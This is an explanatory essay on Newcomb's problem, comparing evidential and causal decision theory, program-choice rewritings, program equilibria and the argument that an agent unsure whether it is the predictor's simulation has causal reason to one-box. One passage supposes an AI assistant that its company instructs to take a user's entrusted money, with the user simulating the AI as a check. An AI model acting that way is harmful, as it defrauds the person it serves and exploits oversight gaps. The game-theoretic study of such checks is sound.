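# Whether Newcomb's Problem Needs Acausal Influence or Only a Predictor That Simulates the Chooser

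## What is Newcomb's problem, and what would acausal influence be?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

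So most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand, although nobody's choice puts money into a box. Some philosophers take this to show that a choice can matter through something other than what it causes. Others reply that a predictor this accurate would have to simulate the agent by going through the agent's deliberation and reaching a choice. They argue that, if so, one-boxing may earn the million through ordinary cause and effect.

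The order of events matters a lot, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets it out more carefully than most. The predictor examines the agent, and may also look into the agent's history. It then makes its forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. After that, nobody can alter the contents. Only then does the agent go into a separate room, with ample time and with pencil and paper, to think and choose. Neal insists on the ample time because any thinking the agent did while the predictor was still at work could influence the forecast, which would give one-boxing an ordinary causal rationale. The agent knows everything about the set-up except the forecast, including how accurate the predictor is. Each agent plays once and cares only about the money, so there is no reputation to build.

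| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more. This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, and it does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who helped prepare the boxes, knows what the opaque one contains, and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even having such a friend.

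The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record of accuracy. Because the predictor very probably foresaw the agent's choice, the million is very probably there if the agent takes one box and missing if the agent takes both. By this reasoning, the agent should expect about $1 million from taking one box and about $1,000 from taking both.

In a commentary that Gardner published as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reviewed the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. He counted 89 for taking one box and 37 for taking both. The other 22 proposed a way to cheat, or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. One-boxers point out that they are the ones who end up rich. Two-boxers answer, in Schwarz's comparison, that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they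 fly business class. A one-boxer who won a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum.

### The two formulas

Decision theorists have developed each argument into a general theory. Under both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each of an act's possible outcomes by a probability, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

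Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states (the opaque box is full, or it is empty), and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. Let utility be proportional to money, and let R be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for both choices. Then, as Neal works it out,

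V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, which means R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip. This threshold depends only weakly on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55.

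Nozick thought the problem would divide people only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. In any case, EDT's formula has no threshold at "almost certain", so anyone who one-boxes at 99% accuracy because EDT recommends it also has to one-box at 51%.

These probabilities have to be the agent's own, given everything the agent knows. Someone facing a 90% accurate predictor might suspect that they are among the 10% of people it predicts wrongly, and then 0.9 is the wrong probability to use. Neal therefore stipulates that nothing the agent knows should change the probability of a correct prediction given either choice.

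Causal decision theory (CDT) ignores any shift in probability that the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several versions, which agree about Newcomb's problem. David Lewis's is the easiest to apply:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Two of them matter here: "the opaque box is full whatever I do" and "the opaque box is empty whatever I do". The act cannot cause either to be true, so each keeps the same probability in both calculations. Writing q for the probability that the box is full,

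U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The gap is $1,000 for every value of q, even for an agent who has noticed a strong inclination to one-box and is nearly sure that the million is there.

In most of life the two formulas give the same advice, because the acts that indicate good outcomes also help cause them. They can give different advice when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. A decision problem with that feature is a Newcomb-type problem, and it need not contain a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are psychological twins in separate rooms, each one's cooperation is evidence that the other is cooperating too, but does not cause the other to cooperate.

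### Backward causation and acausal influence

When Nozick discussed the problem in 1969, he set aside the possibility that the choice causes the earlier forecast. He granted that an agent who believed this, or who thought the predictor could see into the future, should take only the one box. The predictor he described examines the agent beforehand and applies a theory to what it finds. The agent's earlier state helps explain both the forecast and the later choice, but the choice does not help explain the forecast.

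A simulation inside the predictor runs before the predictor fills the box, so if its choice affects the contents, it does so forwards in time, which is consistent with Nozick's exclusion of backward causation. It is less clear that such a predictor meets his other demand, that the agent's decision should play no part in explaining the forecast. That seems to depend on whether a choice made in the simulation counts as the agent's.

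Acausal influence is a supposed way in which a choice counts towards an outcome that it does not physically cause. This definition deliberately leaves open how that would work. A cautious defender of EDT might say only that one-boxing is a good reason to expect a full box, and that such reasons ought to guide action. Many people would hesitate to call that influence. Functional decision theory is among the bolder views. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) roughly describe the idea behind these views. The agent chooses the logical fact of what choice it makes, and this fact affects both the physical act and the contents of the box. Neither kind of view requires anything to travel into the past.

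Nozick's 1974 commentary describes a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in one's middle thirties, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarly pursuits. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he takes up baseball because he reasons that choosing academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career does not affect who his father was. He concluded that dominance reasoning fails only if the acts influence the states, and that merely changing our estimate of the states is not enough.

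He was cautious about the parallel, writing that anyone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one must also explain why the unclear one is less clear. A one-boxer could start by noting that the gene tilts the man's deliberation one way, whereas an accurate predictor's forecast matches the outcome of the agent's deliberation, whatever it is. Much of the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is about whether that difference amounts to influence.

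### Judging a policy and judging an act

Some of Nozick's correspondents said that their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had started to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor's data would include that intention. A few of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor. If it made the forecast before they had ever considered the problem, they would take both boxes.

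These readers had noticed that we can evaluate either an act or a policy. An act is what the agent does on this occasion, with the boxes in front of it. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for what the agent does whenever it faces the choice, and we can ask before the problem begins which policy would be best to have. Nozick discouraged randomised policies by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, and Cooper and colleagues allow randomising in their general treatment.

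A causal decision theorist can hold that one-boxing is the better policy even though two-boxing is the better act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconciliation of this kind, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, because the disposition will prompt a favourable forecast, but one-boxing itself remains irrational.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policy-maker who could bring a whole population to follow one decision theory, for instance through education. In Sjölander's causal model, the act has no effect on the forecast, which comes first, but the agent's decision theory does, because a predictor may pick up signs of how the agent thinks. Assume that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box. A population of CDT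 agents then does better on average than a population of EDT agents only if installing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the small sum divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the standard stakes. The calculation, which uses only forward causation, therefore favors CDT only if the agents' decision theory has almost no effect on the forecast.

CDT recommends planning to one-box only if the agent can still affect the predictor's evidence. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. After birth, the agent can no longer affect that evidence, so CDT recommends planning to two-box. For this reason they judge policies by a broader standard, in the spirit of EDT. They call a policy ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected payoff, counting everything that varies with the policy,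 whether or not the policy causes it to vary. By that standard, one-boxing is also optimal against the DNA-based predictor, provided the predictor is accurate.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that one-boxing needs no acausal influence could mean at least three things, and they need quite different support.

They might mean that at some earlier time ordinary causal reasoning recommends becoming a one-boxer. This is the claim that Sjölander's calculation supports, and two-boxers can consistently accept it. It holds only if the agent can act before the predictor has gathered its evidence. It also doesn't help an agent who never prepared and is now looking at the boxes.

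Or they might mean that causal reasoning favours one box even then, at the moment of choice. The sums above put two-boxing ahead by $1,000 for every q, but they assume that the agent is facing the real boxes after the predictor has finished. An agent who might be the simulation can't assume that. It still chooses by CDT, but with different beliefs about where it is.

The most ambitious reading is that every Newcomb-type problem has an equivalent in which all the dependence is causal. Cooper and colleagues ask whether there is always an equivalent scenario in which the dependence comes from simulations of the agent. To make the question precise, they use a dependence function, which gives how the other party, such as a predictor or a twin, behaves for each policy the agent might have. For instance, if the agent cooperates with probability p, the twin cooperates with probability F(p). The question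 is then which functions F a set of simulations can reproduce, and answering it requires a proof.

One can accept that causal reasoning favours taking one box when the predictor actually simulates the chooser, yet doubt that anything similar works for twins or genes. The opposite combination is also possible. A causal equivalent of a problem is another situation with the same pattern of payoffs. An agent who knows that the predictor relied on a questionnaire is not obviously entitled to reason as if the predictor had run a copy of the agent.

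## Can the problem be rewritten as choosing a program that the predictor runs?

Suppose the agent is a computer program, and the predictor makes its forecast by running that program. A human author writes the program, submits it and keeps the winnings. Newcomb's problem then fits into a few lines of code, here in the style of the Python language:

```
def world(agent):
    forecast = agent()            # the predictor runs the program
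    if forecast == "one box":
        opaque = 1_000_000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = agent()              # the same program faces the boxes
    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1_000
```

The author decides what `agent` does, and `world` returns the winnings in dollars. A program that always answers "one box" earns $1,000,000, and a program that always answers "both boxes" earns $1,000.

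The submission comes before both runs and causes the result of each, so this version needs no acausal influence. No act at the boxes could change the probability q that the opaque box is full, but q now depends causally on which program the author submits. CDT therefore recommends submitting the one-boxing program, and so does EDT.

If the predictor either runs the submitted program or tosses a fair coin, causal reasoning about which program to submit agrees with evidential reasoning about which boxes to take at every level of accuracy. Suppose the predictor runs the program with probability r and otherwise tosses the coin. Replacing a two-boxing program with a one-boxing program raises the chance of a full box by r, which is worth r × $1,000,000, and gives up $1,000. The one-boxing program is therefore better whenever r is above 0.001. The predictor is right with probability (1 + r)/2, so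 this threshold corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, above which EDT also favours one-boxing in the original problem.

Randomising doesn't help the author either. Let the program one-box with probability p, with fresh random numbers in each run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from 2005, worked out the expected payoff:

p² × 1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × 1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

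This is highest at p = 1.

This assumes that the program gets the same inputs both times. A program that could count its runs would output "one box" on the first and "both boxes" on the second, and earn $1,001,000. The predictor must therefore make sure the inputs don't reveal which run is which.

### Circuits, subroutines and oracles

Aaronson's post argued that an agent cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. In the comments, a reader who signed as Boaz put the problem in computer-science terms, as submitting a program. Boaz suggested that your free will is your choice of which circuit to run, possibly a probabilistic or quantum one, but that you must then give that circuit to the predictor and stick with it. You would then clearly want to submit a circuit that one-boxes. Aaronson replied that this was exactly right.

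In Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the program itself makes the choice, rather than an author outside it. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S and an input string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output Y, and the most immediate consequence is that any program that calls S on X will receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as such a program. S should find every place where the universe calls S on X, and choose the output that leads to the best run of the whole program. In the code above, S would find two such calls. It would get $1,000,000 if both returned "one box" and $1,000 if both returned "both boxes", so it would one-box.

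In Boaz's version, the chooser picks a circuit first, and that choice causes everything that follows. In Dai's version, S is already running when it selects its output, and the run at the boxes has no physical effect on the earlier run inside the predictor. Dai also counts what he calls logical consequences. If the predictor runs a different program S′ that always gives the same output as S, then choosing the output of S also determines the output of S′. Ordinary causation explains why submitting a one-boxer pays, but it doesn't obviously justify S reasoning this way mid-run.

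It is also odd for S to evaluate what would happen if it returned "both boxes". If S is a fixed program that in fact returns "one box", it is mathematically false that S returns "both boxes" on the same input. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, accepts such suppositions, and how to compute with them remains its main open question. Schwarz wonders why they don't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such agents are possible, so this supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. His suggestion is close to program choice because it compares different programs without changing what any of them returns.

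A reader of Dai's post proposed a tidier game in which you submit a program that can read the world's source code. The world's code can't read yours, but at certain points it calls an oracle, a black box that always returns what your program will output. In Newcomb's problem, the world's code fills the opaque box if the oracle returns "one box". Your program can try each possible answer by substituting it for the oracle call and simulating the rest of the world. It then outputs the answer that pays best, which is "one box". The oracle can even be an ordinary simulator that has access to your source code through a back door.

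Another participant asked what the oracle was for, since Dai's S could find the two calls by itself. The reply was that the oracle marks the places where the world depends on the agent. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can find those places in arbitrary code, because none can decide in every case how a program will behave. The objector answered that an AI that met a predictor in real life would have to work out for itself that an oracle call was the right model, and by then it might have solved most of the problem. This seems a fair complaint about program choice in general, because writing `agent()` twice in the code already assumes that the forecast and the choice are two outputs of the same thing.

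### Whether choosing a program is choosing at the boxes

A two-boxer can accept that someone choosing a program for the predictor to run should submit one that one-boxes, since the predictor has not yet filled the box. But an agent in Newcomb's problem has no program to submit, and the box is already full or empty when it chooses. On this view, rewriting the problem as a choice of program replaces the original decision with an easier one that nobody disputed.

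The economist Robin Hanson commented on Aaronson's post that at the moment of choice you are better off opening both boxes, but just before the predictor collects its last data on you, you are better off being the sort of person who will later open only one. Game theorists call this time-inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. Aaronson agreed, and added that the problem is strange because "those two moments in time are postulated to be identical."

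Under Neal's conditions they are not identical, since the agent starts deliberating only after the box is closed. Aaronson's reply works only if the deliberation inside the predictor is also the agent's deliberation, so that the agent is in some sense present at both moments. The pseudocode can't establish this claim about who the agent is.

Others have tried to close the gap by moving the decision back in time. Neal discusses Wolfgang Spohn's view that the agent decides before the prediction, even if the agent has never heard of the problem, because later thought only reveals a view that was already latent. The agent would then have submitted its program without anyone noticing. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. He is right about people, but the objection is weaker against a predictor that runs the agent's program. A program can also start out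 favouring two boxes and choose one after working through some arguments, but a predictor that runs it in full will reproduce that change.

This dispute builds on an older one about why one-boxers are rich. One-boxers ask why two-boxers keep leaving with only a thousand dollars if two-boxing is rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978) that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. David Lewis agreed in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that the riches were reserved for the irrational. He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million for them to take by the time they chose.

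One-boxers reply that the predictor does not reward irrationality. They contrast it with an eccentric who reads the agent's code and gives a million only to programs that choose by alphabetical order. A program that picked the same option for a good reason would get nothing, and nobody would blame its reasoning. The payout in `world` depends only on the program's two answers, so a program that reaches "one box" by careful argument gets as much as one that reaches it by superstition. If one-boxing were rational, rational agents would therefore get the million.

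This is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but it doesn't answer Lewis's other point, that no choice a two-boxer could have made at the boxes would have put a million there. The success of one-boxing programs shows which program to write. A two-boxer can accept that, and can agree that one-boxing is, in the terms used by Cooper and colleagues, the ex ante optimal policy and that CDT departs from it, but still ask why someone who is past the stage of choosing policies should act on one.

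### Fearful and Realist

Another diagnosis is that the two sides are playing different games. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, describe two characters, Fearful and Realist, who read the same story and disagree about what each party controls. (Benford, a physicist, had written papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take the one box, asking why anyone would fight a God-like being.)

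Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. Probability theory allows the joint distribution of y and g to be split up in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Fearful uses the upper line. The predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the agent sets P(y). If the predictor is accurate, the agent does best to one-box with certainty. Realist uses the lower line. The predictor sets P(g), and the agent sets P(y | g), which must be the same for both values of g because the agent doesn't know the guess. The agent then does best to two-box with certainty, whatever P(g) is. Each character correctly maximises expected payoff in the game they think they are playing.

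Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor has accuracy α for either choice, and the agent one-boxes with probability p. Among the occasions when the predictor guesses "one box", the agent one-boxes with probability

αp / (αp + (1 − α)(1 − p))

With α = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this comes to 0.9. For Realist, it must equal p, because Realist's choice doesn't vary with the guess. The two are equal only if p is 0 or 1, or if α is one half, meaning the predictor has no skill. So if an agent is free to choose any p independently of the guess, the predictor can't fix its own accuracy. Another version of the paper calls games "over-played" when some combination of the players' strategies is impossible in this way. Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring because the conflict arises for any α above one half.

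They also consider an agent who can first pick which game to play. Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000 against a perfect predictor. Realist's is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor has guessed "one box". The agent should therefore choose Realist's game only if that probability is above 0.999.

Neal rejects the diagnosis because the guess and the choice are statistically independent in Realist's game, which removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers can expect the predictor to be right 90% of the time and still take both boxes, because the guess can be correlated with the choice without being an effect of it. Lewis's formula for CDT, which Neal cites, allows for this.

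Neal is right that Realist does not accurately portray causal decision theorists. Wolpert and Benford try to avoid causality, which they consider controversial, and to use only probabilities. They therefore cannot describe a two-boxer, who thinks the choice is correlated with the guess but does not influence it.

Their account of Fearful holds up better, and it helps explain what choosing a program involves. In a footnote, they say that ordinary game theory could express Fearful's reasoning only as a two-stage game, in which the agent moves first and the predictor responds after seeing the move. They point out that this contradicts Newcomb's order of events. Submitting a program is also a two-stage game, but it preserves Newcomb's order because the program's author moves before the prediction and the program chooses boxes after it. Adding this earlier move to the story puts the program's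 author in Fearful's position.

### When the agent can read the predictor

Now suppose the agent can also run the predictor's program, and begins by doing so to find out what is in the box. The predictor's program runs the agent, which runs the predictor, and so on. Neither finishes, so the predictor never makes a forecast and the agent never chooses. Even if the agent could finish its simulation, it could then do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecast, and no predictor could be right about it.

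Sometimes more than one answer is consistent. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies players who write out their strategies for sharing or taking a sum, and a language model works out what each strategy implies. A player using the "Mirror" strategy treats the other player as that player would treat them if the roles were reversed. If both players reciprocate like this, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rules, and unwinding the recursion for any finite number of steps doesn't select between them. The paper favours sharing because anyone who writes a reciprocal strategy evidently intends that outcome, but this is an interpretation of the writer's purpose and doesn't follow from the code.

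A predictor can avoid the regress by reasoning about the agent in general terms instead of running it. Gary Drescher described a case where this goes wrong, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor knows roughly how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent reasons as Wei Dai recommends and has enough power to simulate the predictor completely. It does so, learns the forecast, and treats it as fixed whichever act it considers, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and would have done better if it had lacked the computing power to simulate the predictor.

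*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a LessWrong post by orthonormal, makes this precise. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will one-box or a proof that it will two-box, acts on the first it finds, and leaves the box empty if it finds neither. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. One of them uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. The other can only search proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the set theory ZFC, which is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

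If the predictor uses PA and the agent uses ZFC, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Because ZFC proves that PA is sound, the agent can prove that it will one-box if and only if PA proves that it will. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it finds no proof that another action leads to more.

If they exchange axioms, the agent two-boxes and the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can now search further than the predictor, but its axioms, PA, can't prove that the predictor's, ZFC, are consistent. Whichever forecast the predictor made, the agent could work out what is in the box and would prove that two-boxing earns more. The predictor proves in advance that this will happen. A comment under the post points out that the agent can't be sure the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it is right to two-box. The commenter still worried that the agent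 proves one-boxing would earn nothing and never proves that it would earn a million.

Anyone submitting a program to either of these predictors could easily earn the million with a short one that always answers "one box", because such a program is easy to prove things about. The sophisticated agent loses because it computes the forecast and so knows what is in the box before it chooses. So even when all the participants are programs with known source code, the best program to submit can differ from the act that looks best in the middle of a run. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists later attempts on the problem, including one about whether the problem is "fair", which revives the dispute about rewarded irrationality.

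### Programs that read each other and still finish

Game theorists study mutual reading systematically through program games, in which each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the outputs are the moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called the programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The game also needs a rule for programs that never halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either assumes that all programs halt or counts a failure to halt as a default move, such as defection.

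Tennenholtz avoided the regress by having programs compare code without running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program called CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. Tennenholtz used the same method to prove that any payoffs the players can jointly produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as no player gets less than the others could hold them down to. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method is fragile, because if two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the versions defect against each other.

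Other programs search for proofs about their opponent's behaviour. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove that they cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of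 such programs into the proof-checking language Lean, and the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that this kind of cooperation now has a machine-checked proof.

Duclaux and colleagues also let a program receive only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution always picks out the true program, the result is an ordinary program game. If it never varies with what the opponent submits, each player is in effect choosing a move in the original game, and players no longer cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the choice of program earns its author money only to the extent that the prediction depends on that choice.

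Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust program equilibrium" (2019) comes closest to a predictor that runs the agent. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other, but the chain has a chance ε of ending at every level. With ε = 0.01, there are 99 nested simulations on average. The deepest one cooperates and each one above copies that move, so the original program cooperates too. If a player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects against it 99% of the time.

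The same device gets the million in Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the predictor and one-boxes if the forecast is "one box". The chain ends with certainty, and every level one-boxes. Another program might keep the first step but otherwise do the opposite of the forecast. If every run uses fresh random numbers, that program one-boxes with probability 1/(2 − ε), or slightly more than half the time. By Aaronson's formula it earns about $503,000 on average, almost half a million less than the first program.

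Random stopping works less well with more players. A program that simulates two others, each with probability 1 − ε, starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and unless ε is at least one half, the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the program draw its depth at random and then pass shortened random sequences to the programs it simulates, so that they all run at shallower depths. If the players share a source of randomness, this recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based programs can recover them all without a shared source.

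In Newcomb's problem only the predictor simulates, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games with that asymmetry. In its example, Alice considers entrusting $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000, but Bobble could instruct it to take everything, so without simulation Alice walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, which can't react to being simulated, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble instructs it to defect only 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI without simulating it. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

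When a subsidy makes the cost of simulation negative, Alice always simulates. The game then becomes one in which Bobble openly commits first and Alice responds. Program choice has the same causal structure, because the party whose program will be run in effect moves first. Moving first isn't always an advantage. Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation benefits only the simulator in games of pure conflict, and can leave both players worse off when their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

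In all these games except the last, the players submit programs, and even in the last the decision-maker is Bobble, not its AI. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that work on program games typically doesn't treat the programs as rational players. The objection that choosing a program differs from choosing at the boxes therefore applies to the whole approach. In their own model, the agents who act, including the simulated ones, make the choices. A device shows two agents a simulation of their own Prisoner's Dilemma before they move. A single simulation doesn't produce cooperation, because an agent that has watched one defects, knowing that it is real and that its move can't affect the other's. The simulated agents therefore watch simulations too, with a chance of perhaps 1% at each level that the device shows none and the agents must move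 at once.

This is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 0.99. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. Agents who cooperate until they see the other defect are in equilibrium, because an agent gains from defecting only if it is real, which it should consider only 1% likely. An agent cooperates here because the other agent, one level up, may be watching. Kovařík and colleagues stress that the equilibrium does not depend on accepting one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

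## If the predictor simulates you, does causal reasoning favour one box?

An agent in Newcomb's problem can reason much as the agents in that game do, provided it knows that the predictor works by simulating it. The argument has five steps:

1. Before filling the opaque box, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent facing the two boxes. If the simulation takes one box, the predictor puts in $1,000,000. If the simulation takes both, the predictor leaves the box empty.
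2. The simulation's memories and thoughts are like the real agent's. It too believes that it is facing boxes the predictor has already prepared.
3. An agent thinking about the boxes therefore can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation.
4. If it is the simulation, its choice will cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If it is the real agent, nothing it does can change the contents, and taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more.
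5. CDT tells an agent who is unsure what an act will cause to weigh each possible effect by its probability. An even chance of causing a gain of a million outweighs an even chance of losing a thousand, so the agent should take one box.

The last step requires only Lewis's formula for CDT. The two-boxer's calculation used two dependency hypotheses: that the opaque box is full whatever the agent chooses, and that it is empty whatever the agent chooses. An agent who might be the simulation has to add a third, that the box will be full if and only if the agent now takes one box. Everyday decisions often have this structure. Someone who hands in a ballot without knowing whether the count has closed has a causal reason to do so, because the count may still be open.

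In functional decision theory, the agent's choice affects both the physical act and the forecast. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, the agent affects only one of them and doesn't know which.

### Where the argument came from

Several people seem to have found the argument independently. Aaronson posted it on his blog in November 2005, thinking it was new. His later essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) dates the idea to about 2002. Radford Neal included it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), and mentioned in a footnote that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of his on the subject about twenty years earlier. In the same footnote, he credits a blogger called Count Iblis, who posted the idea in December 2005. Stuart (2020), in *Outside the Box*, also credits the physicist David Deutsch.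 Later still, a mathematics student posted the argument on LessWrong after looking for earlier versions and finding none.

In 1979, David Lewis wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand would be to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such a predictor without noticing that the person deliberating might be the replica.

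Aaronson's 2005 post conflates two ideas. It compares the agent and the simulation to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, which suggests that they are one person who acts in two places. Aaronson also asks how you could know which of them you are, which suggests two choosers and uncertainty about which one is you. CDT needs only this uncertainty to favour one box. The 2013 essay is closer to the second idea, and describes two entities, separated in space and time, that are "tethered together" and share interests. If you are the simulation, your decision affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

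In his 2006 paper, Neal also answers the argument that a friend who can see into the boxes would advise taking both. If the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, since the predictor need not have simulated him. Neal thinks that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box.

### How likely must it be that you are the simulation?

Let c be the agent's credence (degree of belief) that it is the simulation. By CDT's lights, the gain from taking one box instead of two is

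c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000 = 1,001,000c − 1,000

With c at one half, the expected gain from taking one box is $499,500, a figure that Neal gives, as do Cooper and colleagues. The gain is positive whenever c is above 1,000/1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001. Even an agent who is 99.9% sure of being the real one gains an expected $1. The argument therefore needs only a small chance that you are the simulation, whereas Stuart summarises it as advice to always assume that you are.

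In general, c must exceed the small prize divided by the sum of the two prizes. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* describes an automaton that wants as many puppies as possible. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor's simulation of the automaton opened only box A, and one if the simulation opened both. By opening only box A, the simulation gains the real automaton two puppies, while the real automaton loses one by doing the same, so c must be above one third. *Newcomb's Paradox* argues that the simulation and the automaton must reason identically, and that the simulation should open only box A because the boxes are still to be filled according to its choice. This argument omits the puppy lost if the reasoner is the real automaton, but if c is one half, opening only box A still gains half a puppy on average.

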